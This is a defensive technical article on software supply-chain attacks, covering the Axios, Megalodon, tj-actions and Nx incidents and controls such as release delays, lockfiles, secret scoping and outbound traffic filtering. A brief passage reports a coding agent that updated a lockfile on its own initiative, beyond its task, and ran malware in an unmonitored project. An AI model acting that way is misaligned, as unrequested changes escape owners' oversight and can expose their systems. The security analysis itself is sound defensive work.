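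Excluding major updates is a sensible way to avoid broken software, because incompatible changes are supposed to come in major versions. But it gives no protection against an attacker, who can choose the version number. The change from 1.14.0 to 1.14.1 is the smallest possible step. GitGuardian says a simple search of GitHub finds thousands of workflows that auto-merge Dependabot's updates.

JHipster merged the update at about 01:17. The first public warning in eSentire's timeline came at 01:46, so a reviewer who searched for news of the release before merging would probably have found nothing. However, Socket's scanner had flagged plain-crypto-js as malware at 00:05, according to Huntress. That was 16 minutes before the attackers published Axios 1.14.1, so a merge rule that checked the scanner's results could have blocked the update.

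Coding agents make such updates too, sometimes as part of another task. In March, attackers also compromised LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. In one case that GitGuardian helped investigate, a coding agent decided to update the lockfile of an experimental machine-learning project, and the update downloaded and ran the malware. The affected company's monitoring didn't cover the project, and the infection was discovered only because the machine was unusually busy.

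Merging can make the damage worse even when the malware has already run in CI. GitGuardian explains that in another attack that month, jobs triggered by an ordinary pull request event had no access to CI secrets and had read-only access to the repository. After a merge, the package also reaches release builds and the developers who fetch the latest code.

### An hour's wait or several days'

Most package managers now let a project ignore releases younger than a set age. The table applies three waiting periods to Axios 1.14.1.

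| Wait before merging | Earliest merge | State of the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 31 March, 01:21 | Available for another 1 hour 53 minutes; public warning still 25 minutes away |
| 3 hours | 31 March, 03:21 | Gone for 6 minutes by the maintainers' timeline, still available by Tafani-Dereeper's |
| 3 days | 3 April, 00:21 | Gone for about 69 hours |

A bot with a three-day wait would never have proposed the update. A four-hour wait would have been enough in this case, but Axios is one of the most closely watched packages on npm, and a malicious release of an obscure package can go unnoticed for longer. GitGuardian says three to five days is generally considered enough to avoid most such attacks, but Tafani-Dereeper cites a Datadog survey in which half of organisations were using third-party libraries within a day of their release.

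The argument for fast updates is that old versions have known security flaws. For example, an advisory in GitLab's database describes a flaw in Axios 1.16.1. If another component in the same program had already corrupted some shared settings, the flaw could put an attacker's values into the login details of outgoing requests. A project that waits a week to install the fix stays exposed a week longer, and attackers can read the advisory too.

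This example uses invented figures to compare merging updates immediately with waiting three days. A project takes in 1,000 updates a year, and 20 of them fix a security hole that affects it. Waiting three days leaves those holes open for 60 extra days in total. If attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a given hole on a given day, the wait adds about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk. If 1 in 20,000 updates is malicious and registries remove 90% of malicious releases within three days, the wait cuts the yearly chance of taking in a malicious update from about 5% to about 0.5%.

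On these numbers, the wait is clearly worthwhile, but a single vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting widely can reverse the result. At a 2% chance of exploitation per day, it would add about 6 percentage points to the risk over three days, which is more than the wait saves. Projects should hold routine updates but let urgent fixes through. An update should qualify as urgent only if a public database lists the vulnerability it fixes, because an attacker can describe any release as a security fix.

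If everybody waited three days before installing a release, scanners would still have that time to check it. Socket's scanner detected the attack without relying on infected machines, and Kurmi describes a detection in an intentionally sandboxed CI run of Backstage, a tool for building developer portals. A common worry is that waiting works only because other people install the release first and get infected, and this is partly true. Huntress noticed the attack because its customers' machines were already running the malware, so some warnings would come later if everybody waited.

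The waiting period also has to apply wherever packages are installed. A delay in Dependabot's settings doesn't affect a developer or agent who installs a package directly. npm has had its own delay setting since version 11.10.0, released in February 2026. GitGuardian recommends setting a delay in every available package manager, including those the team doesn't use, because an agent may pick any of them. An agent can still override the setting, but is less likely to do so by accident.

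### Lockfiles and disabled install scripts

Projects usually specify a range of versions for a package, and a fresh installation takes the newest version in that range. Tafani-Dereeper shows that a project specifying "^1.13.6", which allows that version or any later one below 2.0.0, could have received the malicious release. The range "~1.13.4" allows only 1.13 versions, so it excluded the release. A project can also install Axios indirectly, through another package that depends on it. For example, an Amazon library specifies "^1.12.2".

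A lockfile prevents this drift. If CI installs exactly what the lockfile lists, the build keeps using Axios 1.14.0 until someone changes the file. SANS, a security training organisation, says that a lockfile that pinned the Axios version protected organisations in March, as did a CI policy that suppressed install scripts.

But an update bot changes the lockfile, and once a pull request with a malicious version has merged, the lockfile pins that version just as it pinned the good one. The content hash only confirms that the download is the one the lockfile specifies. Even after npm removes the malicious version, a cache can hold a copy, so NVISO advises rebuilding affected software with clean lockfiles and no cache. A lockfile works best with a waiting period, which controls when its contents may change.

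Disabling install scripts in CI, as StepSecurity advises according to Help Net Security, would have stopped this attack even after a merge. The harmful code ran only from the install script, and Axios never loaded the extra package for anything else. But some legitimate packages need their scripts, for instance to compile a component for the machine they are on. A team can disable scripts by default and allow them for a short list of packages it has checked. *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that npm has since begun to block some things by default, so teams should check what their own version does.

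This control doesn't help if the attackers put the harmful code in the library itself, because the code would then run when a test or the live service loads the library. The attackers in March fully controlled what they published and could have done this, though anyone comparing the two versions would then have had more to notice.

### Checking where a release came from

npm's trusted publishing lets a verified CI workflow publish a release without a stored password, and the registry records that it did so. Version 1.14.0 of Axios had such a record and 1.14.1 did not. A program that compares each release with the previous one could have refused 1.14.1 immediately, without knowing anything about the malware. It might well have accepted 0.30.4, because the older line still relied on a long-lived token, a stored credential that stays valid for months or years.

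Although Axios had set up trusted publishing for its current line, npm still accepted releases made without it. Techzine reports that npm had no option to require trusted publishing. Axios has since begun moving to publishing without long-lived credentials. This should make a stolen token less useful, but an attacker who controls a maintainer's computer may still be able to start the official workflow.

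Trusted publishing can also fail. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name could have published to the affected packages. GitHub says it has shipped fixes. A malicious release made this way would presumably have had a normal-looking provenance record. A provenance check is therefore good at catching a break in a project's usual routine, but it can't show that the code is harmless.

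### GitHub's package firewall

On 20 October 2026, GitHub (2026) put several of these checks into a package firewall, now in public preview. It sits between the public registry and any machine that installs packages, such as a runner or a coding agent's environment. Administrators can set a waiting period, block packages with malware or vulnerability alerts in GitHub's advisory database, and check for releases that lack the provenance record that earlier releases had. If the firewall blocks a harmless package, the user can request an exception.

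Two of these checks would probably have stopped Axios 1.14.1 within the first minute, because it was new and had lost its provenance record. The database check would have been slower because it relies on someone reporting the malware first. eSentire dates the first GitHub advisory report to 01:50, about an hour and a half after the release. For version 0.30.4, the waiting period would have mattered most.

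The waiting period relies on the release date in the package's metadata, which GitHub considers the package manager's responsibility, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*.

The firewall protects only machines configured to use it, so a laptop, runner or agent that still contacts npm directly gets no protection. The preview is limited to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers and supports only npm packages. It would not have helped with the LiteLLM infection, which involved a Python package in a project that the company wasn't monitoring.

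## The Megalodon campaign and secrets sent out during builds

On 18 May 2026, in a campaign researchers named Megalodon, attackers added malicious code to the workflow files of more than 5,500 public GitHub repositories, where CI could run it with access to the projects' secrets. The researchers have not linked the campaign to an AI agent, but a malicious change from an agent could steal secrets in the same way.

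### How the commits got in

SafeDep, the security company that uncovered the campaign, counted 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories between 11:36 and 17:48 UTC, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is roughly one commit every four seconds, so the attackers must have automated the work. They used the names of made-up bots and wrote commit messages describing routine CI maintenance. StepSecurity points out that such messages blend in easily in a busy repository, and that workflow files get far less scrutiny than application code.

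The attackers used two versions of the malicious workflow. The mass version was a new workflow file that ran on every push and pull request. The targeted version stayed idle until someone started it by hand, or remotely with a stolen GitHub token. SafeDep describes the choice between them as a trade-off, since the targeted version runs in fewer places but is less likely to attract attention.

According to SafeDep, the attackers got in with stolen access tokens and deploy keys, which give a machine access to one repository. StepSecurity says they pushed directly to the default branch, normally main, of repositories with weak branch protection. If so, there was no pull request and no merge rule to satisfy. OX Security's *Megalodon* says instead that owners merged fake pull requests. OX Security independently confirmed that more than 3,500 repositories contained the malicious file. But its account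 would require thousands of owners to accept a stranger's pull request within days, and attackers with write access would not have needed their approval.

Requiring a reviewed pull request for the main branch would have blocked many of these pushes, but not all, because GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection by default. The affected repositories belong to fairly few accounts. One list has 978 account names, an average of 5.7 repositories each, so many of the stolen credentials probably belonged to the repositories' administrators.

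Protecting the main branch also does little to protect the secrets. Someone with write access can push a workflow file to a new branch, and GitHub can run it there before anyone considers a merge. Requiring only that tests pass before a merge would have hindered the attackers slightly, if at all, because someone with a stolen token can open a pull request and turn on auto-merge, and an extra workflow file breaks no tests.

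### What the attackers took and how SafeDep noticed

On a runner, the malicious code collected cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), package registry tokens and the job's environment variables (named values that CI passes to programs, often including secrets). It also searched the project's files for more than 30 patterns typical of passwords and keys. It then sent everything to a single outside server.

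The figure of 5,561 is the number of repositories that received a commit. The number that lost secrets is unknown and could be much smaller, because the idle version may never have run in some repositories and others have no secrets to steal.

SafeDep discovered the campaign through the npm package of Tiledesk, an open-source live-chat platform. Tiledesk released infected versions between 19 and 21 May, which SafeDep traced to a commit from 18 May. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* quotes SafeDep's finding that the attackers never touched Tiledesk's npm account. The usual maintainer unknowingly published from the altered repository, so neither stronger login rules at npm nor a check for an unusual publisher would have stopped the infected releases.

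OSV's *MAL-2026-4228* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists six infected versions. It appeared on the morning of 21 May, nearly three days after the campaign began. OSV advises treating any computer with the package installed as fully compromised. That advice is probably too pessimistic, because the malicious code was in a workflow file inside the package, and GitHub runs only the workflow files in a repository's workflow folder. SafeDep also says the code targeted CI runners and did not run when someone installed the package. Replacing the secrets is still safer for a team that isn't sure what ran on its machines.

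### Where the credentials came from, and later campaigns

Hudson Rock, a company that sells data on infected computers, investigated how the attackers got their access. Writing on InfoStealers, it reports that 331 of the 978 account names (34%) matched computers infected with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and tokens. It then checked one unmatched account by hand, found an infection there too, and concluded that all the accounts came from infostealer data. One extra case can't support that conclusion. Hudson Rock also doesn't say how many unaffected GitHub accounts would match its database, so the 34% is hard to interpret. Infostealers are still a likely source of many of the credentials.

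At about the same time, npm cancelled a class of access tokens that could publish packages without two-factor authentication. SecurityWeek reports that npm did this in response to a different attack, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm. Cancelling the tokens could not have helped Tiledesk, because the attackers never used its npm account.

Similar campaigns followed in the autumn. The largest so far began on 10 November, when attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The pull requests tested where the accounts had write access. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attackers' malware then ran in more than 1,800 repositories, about 3% of those probed. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives 1,970. Both infection counts come from the security company Aikido and cover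 only what is publicly visible.

In November, the attackers sometimes put the malicious workflow on a temporary branch, so they didn't need to change main. They also forged passing status checks to get past branch protection. A test-only gate is especially vulnerable to this because the attacker can fake the one result it requires. Requiring that result to come from a specific app makes this harder.

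Accounts hit by an October campaign were significantly more likely to be hit again in November. Aikido thinks different attackers were responsible. The simplest explanation is that some owners had not replaced their stolen credentials, or had not noticed the theft. When Aikido counted the probing pull requests, 92% were still open.

### Four conditions for build-time exfiltration

An attacker can steal and use a build's secrets only if four conditions all hold. In the table, "egress denial" means blocking all outbound traffic, or all except traffic to listed destinations.

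| Condition | In the Megalodon campaign | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the attacker chose runs on the runner | Stolen credentials allowed new workflow files | Review before CI runs the code |
| Data worth taking is within the code's reach | Jobs had access to cloud keys and tokens | No secrets in jobs that run unreviewed code |
| An outbound route exists | Most runners could contact any server | Egress denial |
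| Nobody notices in time | SafeDep found the campaign days later | Monitoring, and quick replacement of stolen secrets |

Removing any one of these conditions is enough in principle, but some are easier to remove than others. A project can rarely be certain that all the code on its runners is harmless, because CI exists to run new code and even a reviewed change can bring in an outside package that nobody on the team has read.

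It is also difficult to notice a stolen key in time to cancel it before the thief uses it. The November malware used the cloud credentials it found to break into cloud accounts. It also removed its changes from the repository within a minute and deleted the logs. A person who reads an alert an hour later can limit the damage but is unlikely to prevent it.

This leaves the secrets and the outbound route as the best places to start, preferably with controls on both. If each control fails in one attack out of ten and the failures are independent, both fail in one attack out of a hundred. The failures won't be independent if one administrator's account can switch off both controls, so it helps to have different people manage them.

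GitHub says in its 2026 security roadmap that its hosted runners allow unrestricted outbound access, and it names the attacks on tj-actions and Nx among the reasons to change this.

### Why the job still reports success

A CI system runs commands without checking what they are for. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit status. Zero means success, and any other number normally makes the step fail. The job passes if every required step succeeds.

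A command that sends a file to a server can finish with exit code zero, like any other command. The tennis club's extra line does, so the build continues and the pull request gets its green tick. StepSecurity notes that the Megalodon step also ended normally and that users saw no crash.

A failed job can leak secrets too. If the build breaks just after the key is sent out, CI reports the build error, and the developer fixes it without suspecting anything else.

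A team has to look beyond the test results to find a theft. CSO Online's *GitHub Actions abused by Megalodon attack to slip malicious commits* (2026) relays SafeDep's advice to check workflow runs for unexpected manual starts and to review the cloud provider's logs. The cloud logs are particularly useful because deleting a run on GitHub doesn't delete the record of logins at Amazon or Google.

### Which builds receive secrets

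On GitHub, a job's access to secrets depends mainly on where the branch is and which event starts the workflow. Under the ordinary pull_request trigger, a change from a fork runs without the repository's secrets or permission to write to the repository. If a stranger proposed the tennis club's extra line from a fork, CI might run the line, but it would have no cloud key to send.

Only someone with write access can push to a branch inside the repository, so GitHub treats the code there as trusted and gives the job the secrets that its workflow file requests. Code from a fork gets no secrets, even if a volunteer has contributed that way for years. A coding agent often works on a branch inside the repository, so its code may run with production keys before anyone has read it.

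GitHub's hold on Copilot's CI runs is meant for this case. GitHub (2025) introduced it in April 2025, using its existing mechanism for forks. The run stops before any job starts, and anyone with write access can release it. The hold is still the default. In June 2026, GitHub also began letting pull requests from its Actions bot run CI, but only after a user approves, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*.

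The hold is useful, but approving an agent's run can expose more than approving a stranger's. A run from a fork normally can't access secrets even after approval, while GitHub warns that workflows on Copilot's branch can access sensitive ones. People usually approve a run to find out whether the tests pass, often before they have reviewed the change properly.

The hold also depends on which account makes the change. An agent on a developer's laptop usually pushes with the developer's credentials, so GitHub treats its work as the developer's. Teams that use such agents have to protect their secrets in some other way.

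A different trigger, pull_request_target, removes the protection that forks normally provide. It runs the workflow file from the project's own branch, with access to secrets, even when the pull request comes from a stranger. This is reasonably safe for a job that only adds a label or posts a welcome message. The trigger becomes dangerous if the workflow downloads the stranger's version of the code and builds or tests it, because that code can access the secrets.

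Projects have practical reasons to take this risk. For example, an AI reviewer needs a key for its model provider, but a pull request from a fork can't get one under the ordinary trigger. *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI tools in CI, describes this conflict in one vendor's workflow. The workflow ships with the safer trigger, and the vendor documents the riskier one as an option, with a security warning.

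GitHub has announced that it will block pull_request_target by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, with exceptions. This should protect many projects whose maintainers don't know about the problem. The change won't stop attackers who use stolen credentials to push to a branch inside the repository, as the Megalodon attackers did.

### Controls on secrets

The most effective step is to give test jobs no secrets. The tennis club can test its booking list with invented members and a temporary database, so its tests never need the production cloud key. Tests that must contact a real service, such as a payment provider, can use a separate test account with no real money or customer data, and the project can wait to run them until after review.

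Publishing and deployment need real credentials, so they belong in a separate release job that starts after the merge. A project can keep these credentials in a GitHub environment, a named stage such as "production", and configure it to accept only jobs from the main branch or to wait for a person's approval. A test in an unmerged pull request then can't read them. Publishing tokens are especially worth separating because, according to GitHub, attackers now often steal secrets to publish malicious packages from their own machines.

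A separate release job can publish malicious code, though. Tiledesk's maintainer used legitimate credentials to publish a repository that already contained the malicious file. Someone still has to check what changed since the last version.

Each job on GitHub also receives a temporary token for the repository. Most test jobs need it only to download the code, so it should be read-only. An attacker who steals a read-only token can't use it to push a commit or start the idle version of the Megalodon workflow. SafeDep thought that if even a small share of the 5,561 repositories had yielded usable tokens, the attackers would have had enough targets to start that version on demand.

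Cloud access can be temporary too. With OpenID Connect (OIDC), a CI job requests a signed statement from GitHub showing which repository and branch it is running for. The cloud provider checks the statement and returns credentials that expire, often within an hour, so the project doesn't store a cloud key in CI. An attacker who steals these credentials can use them only briefly, whereas a stolen key that is valid for a year may expose the project for months.

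But an automated attacker doesn't need an hour. Robert, an infrastructure blogger who still recommends OIDC after Megalodon, stresses that it does not make code harmless inside a job that is allowed to use the credentials. The November malware created new long-lived keys in Amazon's cloud. It also changed the rules on who could log in, so replacing every stolen secret did not lock the attackers out. A CI job's cloud role should therefore not be able to create keys or edit access rules. The tennis club's job only needs permission to upload a new version of the booking service.

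Several of these controls depend on the workflow file, where a job requests its secrets and can request a more powerful token than the project's default. The restrictions in that file still apply to a malicious line in a test or build script, but they may not apply if the attacker can edit the file. The most important restrictions should therefore be set outside the repository's files, in GitHub's settings or the cloud provider's.

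GitHub planned to address this with scoped secrets. Under the roadmap, a project could tie a secret to a particular branch, environment or workflow, and a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive it. Scoped secrets would probably have protected many repositories from the mass version of Megalodon, which added a new workflow file. Whether they would protect against changes to an existing workflow would depend on how the project had set the limits. If a secret were tied only to the file's name, an attacker who replaced the file's contents might still get it.

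The March 2026 roadmap set targets of three to six months for a public preview of scoped secrets and six months for general release. It is unclear whether GitHub has met either target, so teams shouldn't rely on scoped secrets until the option appears in their own settings. Another feature on the roadmap, workflow execution protections, had reached public preview by July, according to GitHub. It lets an organisation decide centrally who may start workflows and which events may start them. For example, an organisation could ban pull_request_target everywhere or let only maintainers start a workflow by hand.

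### Source code on the runner

A job with no secrets can still leak data. The runner needs a copy of the source code to build and test it, so any program on the runner can usually read that copy and send it out. This hardly matters for a public project, but a company's code may be among its most valuable property, and it can also show an attacker where the product is vulnerable. The November malware took source code as well as credentials, and Cybernews reports that the campaign affected private repositories.

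The code may also contain old credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* describes how the October malware searched each repository's complete Git history, the record of all earlier versions. If a developer commits a password by mistake and later deletes it, the password stays in that history, so the team has to replace it.

Downloading only the latest version of the code to the runner leaves less for malware to search. However, malware may be able to fetch the rest of a private repository with a read-only token, and the latest version is itself worth stealing. Since the build needs the code, the remaining option is to restrict where the runner can send it.

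## Filtering outbound traffic on GitHub's runners

GitHub acknowledges in its March 2026 roadmap that its hosted runners' unrestricted outbound access makes data theft easy, lets a build fetch packages from any registry, and leaves it unclear which traffic is expected. Filtering removes the outbound route, one of the four conditions for build-time exfiltration, and doesn't depend on anyone recognising malicious code.

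Some teams can already get runners with a filter. Since 2024, a company has been able to place GitHub's runners inside its own private network in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The company's existing firewall rules then apply to the runners automatically, according to GitHub (2024). This suits a business that already has such a network but is far too much work for the tennis club. Depot and Namespace, which rent out their own runners for GitHub's CI, offer simpler filters that the customer must switch on in a settings page. Depot's *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners* explains that the company's machines also allow every outbound connection until someone changes the default rule.

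### From a traffic record to an allowlist

Few developers can list every server their build contacts, so a team normally starts by recording the traffic. StepSecurity's *Harden-Runner* documents a widely used tool of the same name, which has two modes. In audit mode, it logs each outbound connection and the CI step that made it, but lets nearly all of them through. It then suggests an allowlist of destinations from the job's current and past runs. The team checks the list, removes whatever it can't explain and switches to block mode, where connections to destinations not on the list fail.

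For the tennis club, the record might show four destinations: GitHub for the source code, npm for packages, the payment provider's test service, and a company that collects usage statistics from one of the build tools. The booking service doesn't need the last one, so the club leaves it off the list.

The recording has to cover enough runs to catch rare connections. Suppose a build contacts a server in only one run out of 20, for example to download a tool when the stored copy has expired. If the runs are independent, the chance of missing that server is 0.95^30, or 21%, after 30 runs and 0.95^100, or 0.6%, after 100. A job that runs once a month, such as a release, needs its own recording, because 100 test runs don't show which servers it contacts.

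If malicious code is already running in the build during recording, its server appears in the record too, and a team that accepts the suggested list without reading it permanently allows traffic to that server. Somebody therefore has to read the list, which is much easier than reviewing code because a dozen server names take only a few minutes to check and most of them are familiar.

StepSecurity also maintains a blocklist of servers that attackers are currently using. Harden-Runner enforces it even in audit mode, and a project's own allowlist can't override it. The blocklist helps only after someone has identified the server. But the Megalodon campaign sent secrets from thousands of repositories to a single server, and in a campaign like that, identifying the server early could protect all the repositories attacked later that use Harden-Runner.

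A blocked connection doesn't necessarily fail the build. If the malicious line ignores the error, the job continues and the pull request still passes its checks. The key is safe, but the malicious line may be merged. The team should look at the diff whenever the filter blocks a connection to an unknown server.

### Filters inside and outside the runner

On GitHub's own runners, a project installs Harden-Runner by adding it as the first step of each job in the workflow file, so the filter runs on the same machine as the code it is meant to restrict. Code with full administrator rights may be able to change the filter or switch it off, and jobs on GitHub's Linux runners normally have those rights. In July 2026, StepSecurity extended block mode to GitHub's macOS and Windows runners, where the tool could previously only observe traffic, but its documentation lists tamper detection only for Linux.

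A pull request could also remove the filtering step from the workflow file. StepSecurity lets an organisation keep its allowlists in a central store, so a pull request can't quietly add a destination, but on GitHub's runners the step that loads the list is still in the workflow file. Companies that run their own machines can build the filter into the runner's disk image so that a workflow can't leave it out.

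GitHub plans to put a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine. According to the roadmap, the firewall will stay unchanged even if an attacker gains full control of the runner. It would filter individual web requests, so an organisation could set which domains and address ranges a job may contact and which request methods and kinds of encryption it may use. Like StepSecurity, GitHub proposes monitoring traffic first and enforcing the rules once the list of allowed destinations is reliable.

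In monitoring mode, GitHub promises to trace every request to the workflow run, step and command that made it. A firewall outside the machine can't identify the program behind a connection, so this feature presumably relies partly on software on the runner. An attacker with full control of the runner might be able to falsify what that software reports. Blocking would still work, because it depends only on the traffic's destination.

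The roadmap's target for a public preview was six to nine months away, between September and December 2026, and it gives no date for general release. Cloud Posse's *github-actions*, a discussion channel that relays GitHub's announcements about its CI service, has no mention of the preview between early September and the start of December, though a small private trial wouldn't necessarily appear there. Another roadmap item, the locking of CI actions, reached general release about a month late, so a preview in early 2027 would not be surprising.

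GitHub's package firewall is a different product despite the similar name, and does nothing about where a build sends data.

Until the outbound firewall arrives, Harden-Runner is probably the easiest option for a public project, because its free version covers public repositories. Private repositories need the paid version. A filter is well worth having even if a determined attacker might disable it, because most malware that steals credentials from thousands of projects at once isn't tailored to any one of them.

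### The attack on tj-actions

On 14 March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, an action (a reusable CI step that workflow files can call) that lists the files a pull request has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it, most of them through a floating tag. The attackers used a stolen access token to move the existing tags to a malicious commit. The next time a workflow called the action by tag, the runner fetched the altered code. Nothing had changed in the repositories that used the action, so there was no diff or pull request to review.

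The altered action downloaded a second program from Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short pieces of text and code. This program read secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the build log. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository, so the attackers didn't need a server to receive the secrets. According to some later accounts, the malware sent the secrets to an outside server, as such attacks usually do, but StepSecurity originally reported secrets in build logs.

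StepSecurity discovered the attack because Harden-Runner reported that the download came from a host the jobs had never contacted before. The company investigated and warned the public. GitHub took the action offline the next day. Only a few hundred repositories are known to have exposed secrets, and many of those secrets were job tokens that expire when the job ends.

An allowlist in block mode would have stopped this attack by blocking the download of the second program, which the action needed in order to read the secrets. It could not have stopped the action from printing secrets to the log, because every runner has to send its log to GitHub. If the attackers had included the whole program in the action itself, the filter would have had no unusual connection to block or report.

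Whether the filter blocks a download also depends on how a team writes its list. The second program came from one of several GitHub hosts that share a parent domain, and builds routinely download harmless files from some of the others. A list that names only the hosts a build needs would have blocked the program, but one that permits the whole domain with a wildcard for convenience would have let it through.

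A more direct remedy is to stop a moved tag from changing what runs. On 28 October 2026, GitHub (2026) made lockfiles for actions generally available. A command generates a file that records the commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions called by other actions. GitHub then runs the recorded commits even if someone moves the tags. Administrators can require a lockfile for a repository or an organisation, and projects can adopt lockfiles one workflow at a time. Projects could already write a commit's hash directly in the workflow file, and in March 2025 this protected those that had pinned a good version. But that method doesn't cover actions called by other actions, and most people find 40-character hashes tedious to read and update.

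GitHub points out that a lockfile doesn't show whether a dependency is safe. When Dependabot proposes a new version of an action, it updates the lockfile in the same pull request. A project that merges such updates automatically could therefore lock in a malicious version, as some projects did with Axios. But the change now appears in a pull request, where a waiting period or a reviewer can stop it, an opportunity the victims in 2025 didn't have.

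### The attack on Nx

The attack on Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, involved two thefts, and outbound filtering affects each differently. In August 2025, attackers found a flaw in one of Nx's workflow files, which handled pull request titles unsafely and ran with extra permissions under the pull_request_target trigger. The Nx team had already removed the file from the main branch, but an older branch still contained it. The attackers used the flaw to make a publishing job send its npm token to an outside server.

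A publishing job needs to connect to very few destinations, so a strict allowlist would have been easy to write and would have blocked the transfer. Without the token, the attackers could not have published anything by this route. Datadog's review system later flagged this publishing script.

On 26 August, the attackers used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx on npm, where they were available for several hours. The install script searched each user's machine for credentials, then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the stolen data there. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. In the past year's attacks, GitHub has observed stolen credentials being used both immediately, to spread malware, and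 later, for further exploitation.

Most allowlists would have permitted this second theft, because the data went to GitHub. A runner for GitHub's CI can't work without contacting GitHub, and Namespace's filter includes the necessary GitHub domains by default, according to its *Changelog #16*. Many of the infected machines were developers' own computers, which a filter on CI runners doesn't cover.

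| What happened | Destination | Would a list of named hosts have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runners fetched the altered tj-actions code | GitHub | No |
| The action downloaded a second program | A GitHub host for shared text | Yes, if that host was not on the list |
| The program printed secrets in build logs | GitHub's log storage | No |
| Nx's publishing job sent out its npm token | An outside server | Yes |
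| The install script uploaded victims' credentials | New repositories on GitHub | Usually not |

An allowlist stops a compromised dependency from sending out the data it collects only if no service on the list accepts uploads from strangers or from the victim. GitHub, npm, most cloud storage services and many error-reporting tools accept both. Namespace's *Protecting Your Workloads with Egress Filtering* claims that with an allowlist in place, a compromised dependency has nowhere to send the data, but this is false if the list includes any of these services.

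Allowlists are useful despite this limit. An allowlist would have stopped Megalodon from sending out secrets. StepSecurity also cites GhostAction, a campaign that stole more than 3,000 secrets through malicious workflow files. If an attacker has to send stolen data to GitHub instead, GitHub can delete it, search its records and identify the victims. GitHub removed the Nx repositories, but other people had hours to copy them first.

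According to some reports, an AI tool wrote the workflow change that introduced the flaw in Nx. It is safest to treat this as unconfirmed, because a commit can record that an AI tool took part without showing which lines it wrote, and developers were making this type of mistake in workflow files well before coding agents became common. The filter would have blocked the token's transfer whoever wrote the faulty line.

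### Tighter rules for permitted services

Several controls can limit what malicious code can do with a permitted service. The most obvious is to allow downloads and refuse uploads. GitHub's planned firewall would let organisations choose which web request methods to permit, such as GET, which normally asks for data, and POST, which normally sends it. Refusing POST requests to the part of GitHub that manages repositories would have stopped the Nx malware from creating a repository.

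The download-only rule needs an exception for Git, the program that fetches source code, because Git uses POST requests even for downloads. If the tennis club refused every POST request to GitHub, its jobs would fail at the first step. The filter has to recognise the address that Git uses for downloads and allow POST requests to it. GitHub's roadmap mentions rules on domains and methods but not on addresses within a site, so it isn't clear whether the planned firewall could do this. Even a GET request carries a little data, since whoever runs the server can see the address requested. A download-only rule is therefore safest for services whose operators the project trusts.

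A filter could also check which account a request concerns. On GitHub, the tennis club's jobs need only the club's own repository. But web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary filter can read the name of the host but not the repository or the login. To read those, it has to decrypt the traffic and then encrypt it again. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes such a system for isolated machines on Cloudflare's own network. Each machine gets its own temporary certificate authority, which it trusts by default, so the filter outside can read its requests. However, some programs refuse unfamiliar certificates, and the filter becomes a valuable target because it handles every password and key sent through it.

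Cloudflare also uses this position to keep credentials off the machine. The program inside sends a request without a credential, and a proxy outside the machine adds the credential and forwards the request. Malware on the machine can't steal the credential, but it can still use it for as long as it runs, because the proxy adds the credential to the malware's requests too. The credential should therefore grant read-only access.

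Malware may also carry a login for an account the attacker controls. Read-only credentials for the project don't help, since the malware doesn't use them. A proxy that replaces any login in a request with the project's own would stop this, as would a rule that allows access only to the project's repository.

The Nx malware needed a login that could create repositories. A CI job's temporary token works only for the job's own repository, so it cannot create a new one, but a personal access token often can. Projects sometimes store personal tokens in CI because a tool requires one, though this is becoming less necessary. For example, GitHub says its Copilot command-line tool can now run in CI with the job's temporary token, so teams no longer have to store a personal one for it. Removing these stored tokens takes little work and would have made the Nx upload fail on many runners, even without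 a filter.

A team can have runners get packages through a download-only proxy, which fetches them from npm. The filter then blocks direct connections to npm, because npm also accepts uploads from anyone with a publishing token. GitHub's package firewall could serve as the proxy, and the outbound filter would keep runners from bypassing the firewall by contacting npm directly.

| Permitted destination | What the tennis club's job does there | Tighter rule |
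|---|---|---|
| GitHub's code hosting | Downloads the source code | Read-only access to the club's repository |
| GitHub's log storage | Uploads the build log | None that is simple, so keep secrets out of the job |
| npm | Downloads packages | A proxy that only downloads |
| Payment provider's test service | Tries out a payment | Only the club's test account, with invented customers |

The rules can also change during a job. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a machine may contact only GitHub and npm while it installs packages, and loses all web access once installation finishes. The tennis club's extra line runs during the build, after installation, so it could not connect. Install scripts, however, run while the network is still partly open. The malicious Axios release in March would have failed to fetch its trojan, because the server was not on the list, but the Nx malware could have reached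 GitHub. Disabling install scripts during this phase removes most of that remaining risk. Some build systems, such as Nix, go further and fetch every input beforehand, so that the build itself can run without a network.

### Broken builds and changing addresses

A filter also blocks connections that a build legitimately needs, usually after someone else has changed something. GitHub's own coding agent, for example, contacted a single host for its models until February 2026. On 13 February, GitHub announced in *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) that this would change on the 27th, which gave companies with their own network rules two weeks to prepare. In *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent now in effect* (2026), GitHub listed three new hosts, and the right one depends on the user's Copilot plan. According to Cloud Posse, GitHub also added new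 storage addresses for its CI service in the autumn, and any company that lists these addresses one by one had to add them.

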